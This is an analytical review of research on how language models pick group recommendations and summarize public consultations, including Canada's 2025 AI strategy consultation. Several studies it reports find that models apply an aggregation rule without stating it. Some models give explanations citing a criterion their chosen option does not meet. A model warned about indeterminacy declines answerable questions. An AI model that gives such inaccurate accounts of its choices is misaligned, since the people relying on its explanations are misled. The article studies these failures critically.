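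Delegation also changed the recommendations, but the direction depended on the model. It moved Claude and Qwen towards the additive winner in both halves of the experiment. It moved GPT away from the additive winner on random ratings and had no reliable effect on GPT's choices on film ratings. The delegating prompt was the only one that asked for an explanation, so either the delegation or the request for an explanation could have caused the shift. If it was the request, asking a model to justify a group choice can change what it chooses.

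Presentation had a smaller effect. When Du repeated an identical prompt, 8% of GPT's recommendations changed, as did 20% of Claude's and 10% of Qwen's. Describing the same five options as restaurants changed 15%, 20% and 18%, and describing them as trips changed 15%, 24% and 14%. For GPT and Qwen, the new wording seems to have changed more recommendations than repetition alone. For Claude, the restaurant wording added no further changes, but only because so many recommendations changed anyway.

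This instability limits what a group can learn from even an accurate explanation. "I recommend D because it maximizes the lower rating" may correctly explain one response, while the next response to the same prompt recommends C and explains that choice just as accurately. A reader could easily mistake the first explanation for a policy. To learn whether a model has a policy, someone has to run the prompt many times and count how often the model recommends each option.

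The obvious remedy is to let the users decide the rule, though this requires asking them an extra question. The 400 control cases show how often a model asks unnecessarily, because both users had the same favourite and there was nothing to trade off. Even when told to consult the users if reasonable approaches led to different choices, GPT recommended the shared favourite in all of these cases and Claude in 98.5%, but Qwen did so in only 82.8%.

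In another 400 cases the users had different favourites, but the additive rule and least misery picked the same option. Claude made a recommendation in 65% of these cases, Qwen in 20% and GPT in 1%. GPT's caution is defensible, because a third rule might pick a different option. But it would be tiresome for two people choosing dinner, and a ministry that has to decide between the preferences of thousands of people can't hand the question back to all of them. The ministry can instead choose the rule publicly before anyone sees the results.

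Letting a model choose the rule is less troubling if it doesn't also do the calculation. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary code computes the recommendation under each of six rules. A language model trained on survey answers predicts how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find each result, and the system presents the one with the best predicted scores. A statement such as "this is the least-misery choice" is then true because the code used that rule to compute the recommendation.

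The researchers showed 284 people imaginary groups of five choosing a restaurant. On a scale from −3 to 3, the system averaged 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.51 for the additive rule and 0.61 for a rule that has members take turns choosing. It also came first on consensus, with 0.81, and second on satisfaction. Overall, the methods' fairness scores did not differ statistically significantly, but the system clearly beat the additive rule in groups split into two camps. All the judges were outsiders, so the study doesn't show that members of such groups would be happier.

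The model's reasons for preferring a rule deserve less trust than the calculation. To create training material, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write justifications for scores that people had already assigned. The system therefore learned from possible reasons for the scores, which may not be the reasons people actually had.

### Questions the rankings can't answer

In Du's conflict cases, the ratings were complete and only the rule was missing. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang looked at questions that people's preferences leave open in other ways in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which are older than Du's models.

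Suppose someone ranks four dishes in the order pizza, sushi, burgers, tiramisu. We can't tell from this ranking alone whether they would rather have pizza and tiramisu or sushi and burgers. If the dishes are worth 10, 9, 8 and 0 to them, sushi and burgers are worth more, by 17 to 10. If the dishes are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, pizza and tiramisu are worth more, by 11 to 5. Both sets of values fit the ranking. The ranking would be enough if each dish in one pair ranked at least as high as a different dish in the other. The same problem can arise when officials want to know which package of measures people prefer but have only a ranking of the individual measures.

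The models almost never recognized this. On such comparisons with rankings of 50 items, no model answered correctly more than 20% of the time for any type of ranking, and the share was usually zero. They nearly always chose the bundle containing the top-ranked item, even when the other bundle had more than 20 slightly less preferred items. But when one bundle was better item by item, they were almost always right.

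A reader could correct for this habit if the models' responses disclosed it, but they rarely did. Hosseini and colleagues found that, for each model, at most 17% of responses identified the top-item rule as an assumption, and 70% to 100% applied it without disclosing it. Rewriting the ranking as a story about a person choosing a meal made no real difference. GPT-5.2 never gave the correct answer in 60 attempts.

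When the researchers warned the models that preferences might not imply an answer, GPT-5.2 recognized 80% of the unanswerable comparisons, up from none. But its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 100% to 43%, because it now declined to answer some of those too. With a warning that described the specific difficulty, its accuracy fell only to 73%, but it recognized just 27% of the unanswerable comparisons. Solved examples helped most models when they matched the type of question, but hardly helped when they were of another type.

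Du's instruction to consult the users worked much better than this, at least for GPT and Claude. The models were newer, the tables were tiny, and the instruction described exactly the decision that was still open. A planner writing a prompt for a real consultation won't always know in advance which questions the responses leave open.

The models made another unstated assumption when rankings were incomplete. The researchers asked how many people preferred one item to another when some people had left items off their lists. With 50 people, 89% of Gemini's wrong answers and 83% of GPT-5.2's matched the count you get by assuming that people prefer anything they list to anything they leave out. That convention is common for ranked ballots and may often be right, but it is much more doubtful in a written consultation, where someone who never mentions an option may not have thought about it.

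### Counting in larger groups

Large inputs caused errors even when the rankings fully determined the answer. Given complete rankings of 50 items by 50 people, GPT-5.2 always correctly counted how many people preferred one item to another. Gemini was right 90% of the time and Claude 70%. With 100 people ranking 100 items, accuracy fell to 40% for GPT-5.2, 57% for Gemini and 13% for Claude. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong every time at both sizes.

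Most of the miscounts were small. With 100 people, GPT-5.2's and Claude's wrong answers were off by about three on average, and Gemini's by between four and five. Moving three people from one side to the other could reverse a result of 52 to 48 but not one of 65 to 35. GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers were off by 28 on average, enough to reverse most results.

Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by size, but they still got every unanswerable bundle comparison wrong because their programs contained the same assumption. A correct calculation can therefore make an unsupported answer look more trustworthy.

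### Choices that fail the criterion they cite

Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether individual choices meet the criterion given for them, which the 2025 study of explanations had not done. They showed the models several ways of assigning houses to people, or of matching people on two sides of a market, and asked which one the model preferred. Each option satisfied a different criterion. One might have the best total of everyone's ranks, which resembles the additive rule, while another might give the worst-placed person the best possible result, which resembles least misery.

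A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the criterion given top priority in each response, and the researchers compared it with the criterion that the chosen option met. The two often differed, especially when the preferences included ties or gaps. In matching problems, for example, a matching is *weakly stable* if no two people would both strictly prefer each other to their current partners. It is *strongly stable* if there is also no pair in which one person would gain by switching to the other and the other would lose nothing. The models checked for the weaker property and frequently chose a weakly stable matching when a strongly stable one was available.

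Using one model to interpret another is risky, so the researchers checked the judge's labels. One researcher independently labelled 36 responses and agreed closely with the judge (a kappa of 0.86), and two other models mostly agreed with it as well. The exception was assignments with incomplete rankings, where the judges disagreed about whether a remark about giving everybody a house meant that the model was trying to match as many people as possible.

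The paper calls the pattern "intention–action misalignment", but the test can't show as much as that name implies. A model might name a criterion, try to meet it and fail. There is good evidence that this happens, because when the researchers named a criterion and asked for the option that satisfied it, the models often selected one that met only a weaker version. Either way, the explanation is false for the people relying on it. The cause matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because better calculation would correct a failed attempt but not an explanation unrelated to how the model chose.

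### What has changed since 2025

Du's perfect scores are weak evidence of progress over the small models of 2025, because each case had only ten ratings and Phi-4 was already almost perfect with up to 80. GPT-5.2's flawless counting for 50 people ranking 50 items is better evidence. But that task only required comparing two positions in each ranking, which takes less arithmetic than totalling every item, and errors returned when the group and the list doubled in size. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 may handle larger groups better than their predecessors, but Du's cases were too small to tell.

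Models in 2026 still choose a rule without stating which one. This is harder to notice now that their arithmetic is better, because nearly every recommendation correctly applies some respectable rule.

Whether the explanations have improved is less certain. The mismatches come from small models tested in 2025 and from larger ones that had been superseded by the time Hosseini and colleagues published. For the mid-2026 models, Du's worked example with options C and D is encouraging, but it is one case, and two people's ratings of five options are easy to describe accurately. Du collected 6,000 responses to the delegating prompt, which called for a brief explanation each time, and code has already identified the winner under both rules. Checking whether each explanation names the rule that its recommendation fits would be an easy next step.

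## A controlled test of whose opinions AI summaries cover

Code can check which restaurant has the highest total rating, but no simple calculation can check whether a summary covers what 300 people wrote in their own words. Somebody has to judge *coverage*, which means how closely some part of the summary matches a person's stated opinion.

Researchers studying fair summaries used to ask mainly whether the summaries represented demographic groups equally. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a more recent shift towards asking which opinions the summaries cover. It credits Huang and colleagues (2023) with pointing out that a system can suppress minority views even when its summaries are similar in meaning.

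In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected opinions and ratings from 7,500 people in the United States to measure whose opinions AI summaries cover. They called the dataset DeliberationBank.

### Three thousand opinions and 4,500 raters

The researchers chose ten questions. Five asked people to take a side, for example on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, or whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives and what they thought of tipping. For each question, 300 people wrote an opinion, and nobody answered more than one.

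Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then summarized sets of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. Six new people rated each summary, which took 4,500 raters. Before seeing the summary, each rater wrote their own opinion on the question. They then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- *Representativeness*: how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective.
- *Informativeness*: how much useful information it provides.
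- *Neutrality*: whether it gives a balanced view of the issue.
- *Policy approval*: whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

None of these dimensions measures whether the summary is true. This matters because the prompt told the models to give any statistics as percentages, and raters could not tell if a percentage was wrong. Policy approval comes closest to measuring whether a summary leads to the right decision, but it records what people think of the summary, and nobody in the study used a summary to make a decision.

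The models' input did not include the raters' own opinions. A low score for representativeness can therefore mean either that the model left out the rater's view or that nobody whose opinion it summarized held that view.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to extend the test to 18 models, with three summaries for each combination of model, question and input size. There were ten questions and 11 input sizes, from 10 to 300 opinions. Scoring every summary against every opinion in its input would take almost 700,000 judgements, far more than they could collect from people. So they used the human ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings that person would give. At about 0.03 seconds per judgement, it would finish in about six hours. Most of the general-purpose models they tried as judges took more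 than eight seconds per judgement, or about two months in total if they made the judgements one at a time.

### How well the judge predicts people's ratings

The researchers kept back 900 of the 4,500 raters' responses to test the judge. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the raters rank everything in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. DeliberationJudge averaged about 0.48 across the four dimensions. The next-best model in that comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20.

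DeliberationJudge's lead was smaller on representativeness, the dimension that matters most here. It scored 0.47, while GPT-5 scored 0.37 after seeing five examples of human ratings. The largest difference was on informativeness, where DeliberationJudge scored 0.44 and GPT-5 scored 0.13.

A correlation of this size means the judge is often wrong about individuals. Its predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of representativeness. Some of the rest may be impossible to predict, since two people with the same opinion can rate the same summary differently. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so the data can't show how consistent people are or how high a perfect judge would score.

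The test also somewhat overstates the judge's ability. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers divided the responses at random between training and testing, so nearly every summary in the test would also have appeared in training, paired with a different person's opinion. The judge could have learned which summaries people liked without learning much about how to match a summary to an opinion.

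The judge did much worse on unfamiliar topics. Zhu and colleagues collected new opinions and ratings on two further questions, about phones in schools and flexible working. The correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20, and for informativeness from 0.44 to 0.05. GPT-4.1, a much larger model trained on the same ratings, also did worse on the new questions, with its correlation for representativeness falling from 0.29 to 0.16. A real consultation, such as Canada's on its AI strategy, is nearly always a new topic for a judge like this. Anyone using one would first have to collect people's ratings on that topic and check that the judge's ratings matched them.

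A judge that is unreliable about individuals can still be useful for comparing groups, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of opinions. But errors that affect one group more than another do not cancel out, however many opinions are averaged.

Zhu and colleagues checked the judge's averages by ranking the five models that wrote the original summaries, once by human ratings and once by the judge's scores. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher on three dimensions but only 0.60 on representativeness. With five models, a random order would reach 0.60 or higher about 17% of the time, so this check provides little evidence that the judge gets average representativeness right.

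### Eighteen models with similar scores

The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, but they are easier to interpret as points on the raters' scale. Raters also compared each summary with a second one, and fitting these comparisons onto the same scale stretched it from 1–5 to a range of −1 to 7. The researchers then squeezed that range into 0 to 1:

score = (rating + 1) / 8.

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so a 0.1 difference in score equals 0.8 rating points.

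GPT-5-mini had the highest average over the four dimensions, at 0.622, and Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest, at 0.550. On the raters' scale, those are 3.98 and 3.40, a little over half a point apart and both between "neutral" and "slightly good". Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions such as Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.609 against 0.593 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

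The models' scores improved as the number of opinions in the input rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use larger inputs. That may be too harsh, because the first 100 opinions probably contain most of what a typical person would say, and further opinions mostly repeat them. Level scores also mean that the summaries cover 300 people as well as they cover 100.

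The rise from 10 to 100 is harder to explain, since ten opinions should be easier to cover than a hundred. It may come from the judge's training. The judge was trained on ratings by people whose opinions were not in the input, and those people would have been more likely to find their views in a summary of many opinions than in a summary of few. It might therefore give broad summaries higher scores even when scoring them against opinions in the input.

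A planner who wanted only the common points could give a model 100 random responses and expect about the same score as with 300. But the average can't show what happened to rare views, because they barely affect it.

The order of the opinions does not seem to affect how well a summary represents them. In the current version of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and compared representativeness at different positions in the list. They found no consistent rise or fall. They averaged the scores in blocks of 20 positions, so they could have missed an advantage for only the first two or three opinions. An earlier abstract, still on a Stanford web page, listed bias from input order among the risks, and the current introduction still mentions "order bias", but the test does not support this.

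### Two kinds of minority

A *minority opinion* is one that few respondents hold. Zhu and colleagues used two methods to decide which opinions qualified, and tested both methods on the tariff question and the question about how AI had changed people's lives. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each question and gave the models all 1,000 to summarize.

In the first method, each person said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who answered "yes" counted as the minority, and those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" counted as the majority. People had to guess what others thought, so this method identified those who thought their opinion was unusual, whether or not it was.

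The second method relied on the text. A program turned each opinion into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An opinion's embedding is then a point in space, and unusual opinions should lie in sparsely populated areas. To find them, the researchers used the *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded the area around an opinion is with how crowded it is around that opinion's 20 nearest neighbours:

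local outlier factor = average density around the neighbours / density around the opinion.

Density here is roughly 1 divided by the typical distance to the nearest neighbours. If an opinion is typically 0.8 from its neighbours, and they are typically 0.4 from theirs, its density is 1.25 and theirs is 2.5, so the factor is 2.5 / 1.25 = 2. A factor above 1 suggests an unusual opinion.

Zhu and colleagues made these comparisons within groups of similar opinions. They grouped opinions on tariffs by whether the person expected a positive, negative or neutral effect, and opinions on AI into eight clusters of related topics. They counted the 10% of opinions with the highest factors in each group as the minority. This method selected, for example, one person who thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race and another who used AI to help brew kombucha.

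The two methods mostly picked different people, so feeling unusual is a poor predictor of having written something unusual. Of the people picked by at least one method, both methods picked 9.0% on tariffs and 9.6% on AI. The paper also gives an "intersection rate" of 0.018 for tariffs. If this is a share of all 1,000 respondents, 18 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance for groups of these sizes.

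Both groups nevertheless had lower representativeness scores than everyone else. The last column converts the gaps to the raters' five-point scale.

| Who counts as the minority | Question | Gap in score | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | Tariffs | Up to 0.08, depending on the model | Up to 0.64 |
| People who said their view was unusual | AI | About 0.02 | 0.16 |
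| People whose text was unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| People whose text was unusual | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| People whose text was unusual | All ten, with 300 opinions each | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| People picked at random | Tariffs and AI | 0.001 to 0.002 | About 0.01 |

The last row is a control, for which Zhu and colleagues picked opinions at random to form groups in the same proportions as the real minority and majority. They found almost no difference between these random groups. The gaps for real minorities are at least ten times larger, so chance and unequal group sizes do not explain them.

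The control cannot show whether the gaps come from the summaries or from the judge. The judge scored the random groups too, but any difficulty it has with unusual opinions would not create a gap when those opinions were spread evenly between the groups. If a summary reports that people use AI for hobbies and other specific tasks, the person who brews kombucha might feel well represented, but a judge that relies on similar wording would give the summary a low score. This is a serious problem for the method based on embeddings, because it selects people who wrote something unlike what others wrote.

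This is less of a problem for people who said their view was unusual, since their text often resembled everyone else's. One of them, for example, wasn't sure what tariffs would do and wanted more data. This group had the largest gap, on tariffs, which is the study's best evidence that the summaries themselves under-represent some people. But the researchers note that these respondents often expressed themselves with less confidence, and the judge may handle hesitant opinions badly.

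A direct check would use human ratings instead of the judge's scores. The 4,500 raters all wrote opinions, so researchers could test whether those with unusual opinions gave lower ratings for representativeness. Researchers could also ask people whether a summary of their own responses represents them, much as participants in other experiments have rated slates of short statements.

The paper's abstract refers to the "underrepresentation of minority viewpoints", and its introduction to "minority stances", but neither method identifies people by the side they took. If 80% of respondents expected harm from tariffs and 20% expected benefits, someone in the 20% would count as part of the minority only if they also felt unusual or gave an unusual reason. The study therefore does not show whether summaries favour the more popular side of a question, which many planners would most want to know.

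Choosing a better model would not close the gap. Across all ten questions, the average gap for unusual text was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, although the models varied more in overall quality. Better instructions might help more, because the prompt asked only for "an overall summary" and did not mention rare views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* reports that prompts drawing attention to how common different opinions are can improve larger models' coverage of minority views. Smaller models benefit less consistently, possibly because they are less able to estimate how common each opinion is.

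### Could gaps this small change a decision?

Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the gaps would change anyone's decision. An average gap of 0.24 rating points could mean that the summaries represent every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that they leave a few out entirely and represent the rest as well as more common opinions.

Suppose that the summary covers everyone in the majority, and that people rate its representativeness 4 if their opinion appears in it and 1 if it doesn't. A gap of 0.24 points would then mean that the summary leaves out 8% of the minority. On tariffs, 108 people had unusual text, so about nine opinions out of 1,000 would be missing. The largest gap, 0.64 points, would mean leaving out 21% of the people who considered their view unusual. The overlap figures suggest that there were about 110 of them, so about 23 opinions would be missing.

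Losing 23 opinions out of 1,000 rarely matters if the planner wants to follow the majority. Even if all 23 came from the leading side, their absence could reverse a result of 511 to 489 but not one of 520 to 480. Wrong percentages in the summary are a bigger concern for this planner, and the study did not measure whether the percentages were right. Researchers could test this for the five questions with two sides by comparing the percentages in the summaries with a count of the opinions.

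The nine missing opinions could matter much more if the planner wants to avoid serious harm to anyone or find problems that most people haven't noticed. Only one respondent might mention that a proposed rule conflicts with an existing law, or that it would cut off their medical care. That opinion would affect the average only as much as the one about kombucha. Even a gap of zero would not be reassuring then, because a summary could cover unusual opinions as well as common ones overall and still leave out the one response that mattered.

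Gaps of this size are therefore unlikely to change decisions that depend on how many people want something, unless the result is very close. They could change decisions that depend on rare information, but to measure that, someone would have to identify the important rare points in advance and check whether each appears in the summary.

### Tests with public comments and legislators

Other researchers have studied related forms of unfairness, but their results do not confirm the gaps that Zhu and colleagues found. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, concerns comments that people send to US federal agencies about proposed rules. It states that at least ten agencies use language models to analyse them. The researchers had models summarize each of 10,000 comments, first without any information about its author and then with various ages, genders,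 education levels, political affiliations and locations attached. Since the comment stayed the same, they attributed differences between the summaries to the author's supposed identity.

This tests whether models treat the same opinion differently depending on who seems to hold it, which is a separate question from whether they leave out rare opinions. The abstract reports only "initial testing", with an average below 0.5 on an index where 1 means that demographic details make no difference. It interprets this as representing citizens "at less than half of parity", but the index measures changes in wording, so half the score need not mean half the representation. One of its examples is that "she urges" appeared only in summaries of women's comments, as one would expect when a model is told that the author is a woman. The test also needs a baseline for how much a summary changes when the model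 receives the same prompt again. When Du repeated prompts, up to a fifth of recommendations changed, so some of the variation here may have nothing to do with demographics.

*DOCKET* (2026) also uses federal rulemaking, but it tests whether models can write the comments that different groups would submit. About 60% of the claims in the models' comments concerned procedure, compared with 16% in comments by people. Claims based on personal experience almost disappeared, making up 0.8% of the models' claims. If models had the same tendency when summarizing, an agency would learn a lot about legal procedure but little about how a rule affected people's lives. *DOCKET* suggests that its results extend to summaries, but a model that rarely invents personal experiences might still report the ones it is given.

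A different measure of coverage would help with the question that DeliberationBank leaves open, whether summaries neglect the less popular side. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines AI-written statements meant to bridge disagreements between legislators. It groups the legislators into factions according to how they actually align, then calculates

coverage = number of factions whose average score for the statement reaches a threshold / total number of factions.

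In its example, four factions have 5, 4, 2 and 2 members, and the statement covers only the two largest. Coverage is 2/4 = 0.5, although nine of the 13 members (69%) belong to a covered faction. This measure gives every faction the same weight, whereas an average over individuals, such as the one Zhu and colleagues used to compare models, gives a small faction little weight. Equal weighting makes neglect of a small faction easy to see, but it also makes the result depend on where the researchers draw the boundaries between factions. A longer statement can raise its coverage just by mentioning more factions, so a fair comparison needs statements of similar length.

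## Canada's AI strategy consultation

Canada's consultation involved a real decision, unlike the DeliberationBank study. In October 2025, the government asked the public what its next AI strategy should contain. It had language models sort the answers, published a short summary for each topic, and launched the strategy in June 2026. It also published the answers, so outsiders could compare them with the summaries.

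### How the government read 64,600 answers

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge, described the consultation in *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* (2026). More than 11,300 people and organizations gave over 64,600 answers to 26 open questions on eight topics, an average of fewer than six answers per respondent. About 83% of respondents answered as individuals.

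The questions were about how Canada should develop and adopt AI, and none were about whether it should. For example, one question was how Canada could build public trust in AI while addressing its risks. Someone who thought the public was right to distrust AI had to reject the question to say so.

The consultation lasted 30 days. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Even a perfect summary would therefore describe only the people who responded, who may differ from Canadians in general.

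ISED first ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that analyses keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built what it called a classification pipeline, in which language models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. The models were Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, and outside researchers advised on how to find "meaningful minority opinions". In the published text, ISED paraphrased some of the pipeline's output and copied some of it directly.

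ISED reported that the pipeline sorted at least 90% of answers correctly. If that rate held across all answers, up to 6,460 could be in the wrong category. If most of those were unusual answers, a theme could disappear. The figure also covers only the sorting, and a model can sort an answer correctly but still leave its point out of the summary.

The official summaries on trust and education, the two topics discussed below, are about 100 words each. The trust summary mentions calls for certification, independent audits, disclosure and public education, along with concerns about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. It also reports that many people were strongly sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict regulation. It contains no counts, so a planner can't tell whether "many" means 200 people or 2,000, and can't apply any rule that depends on how many people support each measure.

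*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an article by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, counted keywords in the submissions. It found terms related to economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and terms related to harms in 34.6%, and concluded that the public was divided. But a keyword count can't show that, because one person may mention both, and someone who writes that growth isn't worth the damage has used a "benefits" term. Many of the consultation's questions also asked about investment and industry, which affects the totals. BetaKit asked the minister's office how ISED had weighted the responses and received no answer on that point. It also noted that ISED had not published its prompts or explained how it measured the 90% success rate.

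ISED used the same method on 32 reports from its AI Strategy Task Force, a panel of 28 experts. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarize the reports and compared the results with ISED's version. He argues that ISED smoothed over the experts' disagreements, especially on regulation. Some experts wanted it quickly, while others thought it would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. ISED's section on trust supports his point about regulation, since it describes "widespread support" for safeguards and mentions no dispute.

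Geist is less convincing when he writes that ISED ignored the experts' preference for government contracts over grants. ISED did report calls for the government to become an "anchor customer", but it also listed grants approvingly and left out the argument against them. His comparison is also between two sets of AI-written summaries, and it concerns the experts' advice, not the public's answers.

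### Comparing the summaries with random submissions

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation*, by Mahajan, is the most systematic check of the public summaries. It covers two of the eight topics, education and trust, using 5,253 submissions from 2,861 people. In the paper's latest version, the official summaries covered the submissions better on average than random text of exactly the same length, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model.

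Mahajan had reported the opposite in the first version of the paper, a preprint from April 2026. In that version, the official summaries did 9.1% worse than randomly drawn submissions on education and 8.0% worse on trust.

Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text and turned it into an embedding, this time a list of 3,072 numbers. He split each official summary into its six sentences and did the same with them. He then compared submissions with sentences by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Because he had scaled every embedding to length 1, the calculation is simply to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. If embeddings had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of

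0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

A person's coverage score is the similarity between their text and whichever sentence comes closest:

coverage score = highest cosine similarity between the submission and any of the six sentences.

If someone's similarities to the six sentences are 0.31, 0.44, 0.62, 0.50, 0.28 and 0.40, their score is 0.62.

Mahajan built a random baseline to compare the scores with. In the April version, he drew six submissions at random, treated them as the six sentences of a summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage score. He repeated this 2,000 times. The official summaries' average scores were below the baseline's.

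This comparison may have been unfair to the official summaries. A submission could answer three questions, so six submissions could be much longer than six sentences and cover far more points. The later version matched the length exactly, which may explain much of the reversal.

Even after matching for length, random submissions have an advantage because they are in respondents' own words, and embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. An official paraphrase could express a view accurately and still score lower than a typical respondent's phrasing of it. The official summaries' higher average is therefore mildly encouraging, though still a modest achievement because a random sample can represent common opinions well.

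Mahajan also compared the summaries with an *extractive* baseline of passages selected from the submissions. In the latest version, a program chose passages using one part of the submissions, and Mahajan tested them on people in the other part. Within the same length limit, the selected passages scored higher than the summaries, both on average and for the worst-covered people.

Better coverage was therefore possible without a longer summary, at least on this measure. The passages were tested on different people, so they did not merely suit the people the program had seen. But the program chose passages for their coverage scores, whereas ISED was writing for readers. Six well-chosen quotations could also leave a planner unsure how common each view was.

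The coverage score doesn't capture how common a view is either. One sentence about distrust gives a sceptic the same score whether 50 people share their view or 1,500 do. The April version included another measure, based on *optimal transport*, that does depend on how many people hold a view. It calculates how far the submissions would have to move to reach the summary's sentences if each sentence had to receive an equal share, such as a sixth of the submissions in a six-sentence summary. But this penalizes a summary that deliberately gives one sentence to a large group and another to a small one.

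### Who had low coverage

In the April preprint, Mahajan described 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust as "effectively excluded", meaning that their scores were more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16% of any roughly normal distribution lies below that point, so these figures are almost no help in judging the summaries. If a better summary raised everyone's score by 0.1, the average and the cut-off would also rise by 0.1, and the same people would count as excluded.

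The headline result depends on the cut-off. At half a standard deviation below the average, the shares were 31.8% on education and 26.4% on trust. At two standard deviations below, they were 1.6% and 4.6%. A normal distribution would give about 31% at the first cut-off and 2% at the second.

The cut-off ensures that some people have low coverage, but it doesn't determine who they are. To find out, Mahajan grouped submissions with similar embeddings into clusters, nine on education and seven on trust. GPT-4o-mini labelled each cluster after reading its ten most central submissions. In the cluster on distrust of technology and oversight, 88.1% of people had low coverage, compared with 0% in the cluster on building public trust. On education, the worst-covered cluster was critics of educational technology, 78.6% of whom had low coverage.

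Some concentration was inevitable because the clusters are regions of the same space in which Mahajan measured distance to the summary. If one person in a region is far from all six sentences, their neighbours probably are too. Even six randomly chosen submissions would leave some region poorly covered. The important questions are which regions were far from the official summaries and whether those regions would also be far from most random texts of the same length. If they would, the critics' answers may simply be unlike everyone else's. In the controlled tests, people with unusual opinions also had lower scores.

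The order of the clusters stayed the same at every cut-off, and the same clusters were at a disadvantage when two other embedding models were used. The summaries didn't leave out every sceptical group, since only 0.7% of people in one sceptical cluster had low coverage. People who wanted AI regulated could find something close to their view in the official text, but people who didn't trust anyone to regulate it could not. ISED's conclusion that there was "general consensus" on what public trust depends on doesn't fit this second group.

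The wording of the questions may have contributed. People who suggested ways to build trust, as the questions invited them to, would naturally use much of the same vocabulary as ISED, unlike people who rejected the premise.

The scores are less reliable for individuals. When Mahajan switched embedding models, between 86% and 91% of people kept the same classification, largely because most people are above the cut-off whichever model is used. If two models each mark 16% of people as having low coverage, those rates mean they agree on only about 57% to 72% of the people each one marks. Mahajan's open-source auditing tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, generates pages on which participants can check whether a summary represented them. For people near the cut-off, the result of this check would depend heavily on the choice of model.

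People with low coverage on one topic also tended to have low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 had low coverage twice, whereas about 54 would have if the two results were unrelated. The preprint attributes this partly to how people write. A general opinion of AI could explain it equally well, since someone who rejects AI in schools will probably distrust it elsewhere.

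Writing style predicted the scores. After adjusting for other features of the text, Mahajan estimated that being among the shortest fifth of submissions lowered a score by almost 0.04, while assertive words such as "must" and "essential" raised it by about 0.02. In an article on meadowlakeNOW, Scassa had warned that AI might process formal industry submissions differently from passionate ones by people worried about their jobs. The estimates are consistent with her concern, but they don't show that ISED's models neglected short answers, because a five-word answer gives an embedding very little to match even if the summary includes its point.

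### Similar words, different opinions

A coverage score can be too high or too low. Mahajan gives the example of a person who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions "concerns about job displacement" includes this worry in milder terms, but the different wording lowers the score. He therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a summary excluded someone.

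High scores can make an opinion look covered when it isn't. Suppose someone wrote that certification standards and independent audits would ruin small companies. ISED's sentence about calls for certification standards and independent audits uses almost the same terms, so the embeddings could easily be close. This person would then be counted as well covered by a sentence that reports the opposite of their opinion. Auditors who investigate only low scores would never find them.

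The April version used GPT-4o-mini to try to detect such cases by comparing the stance of each summary sentence with that of the ten closest submissions. The comparison was reliable only for education. The model rated one of the six education sentences as matching the respondents' stance, four as softening it and one as reversing it. In the sentence rated as a reversal, ISED said respondents emphasized critical thinking over narrow technical training, while the closest submissions called for the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI-focused training. That looks more like softening, since both give priority to critical thinking.

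"Reliably" here means the model gave consistent answers when Mahajan ran it five times. A model can repeat the same mistake each time, so people would need to check a sample of its judgements before anyone relied on them.

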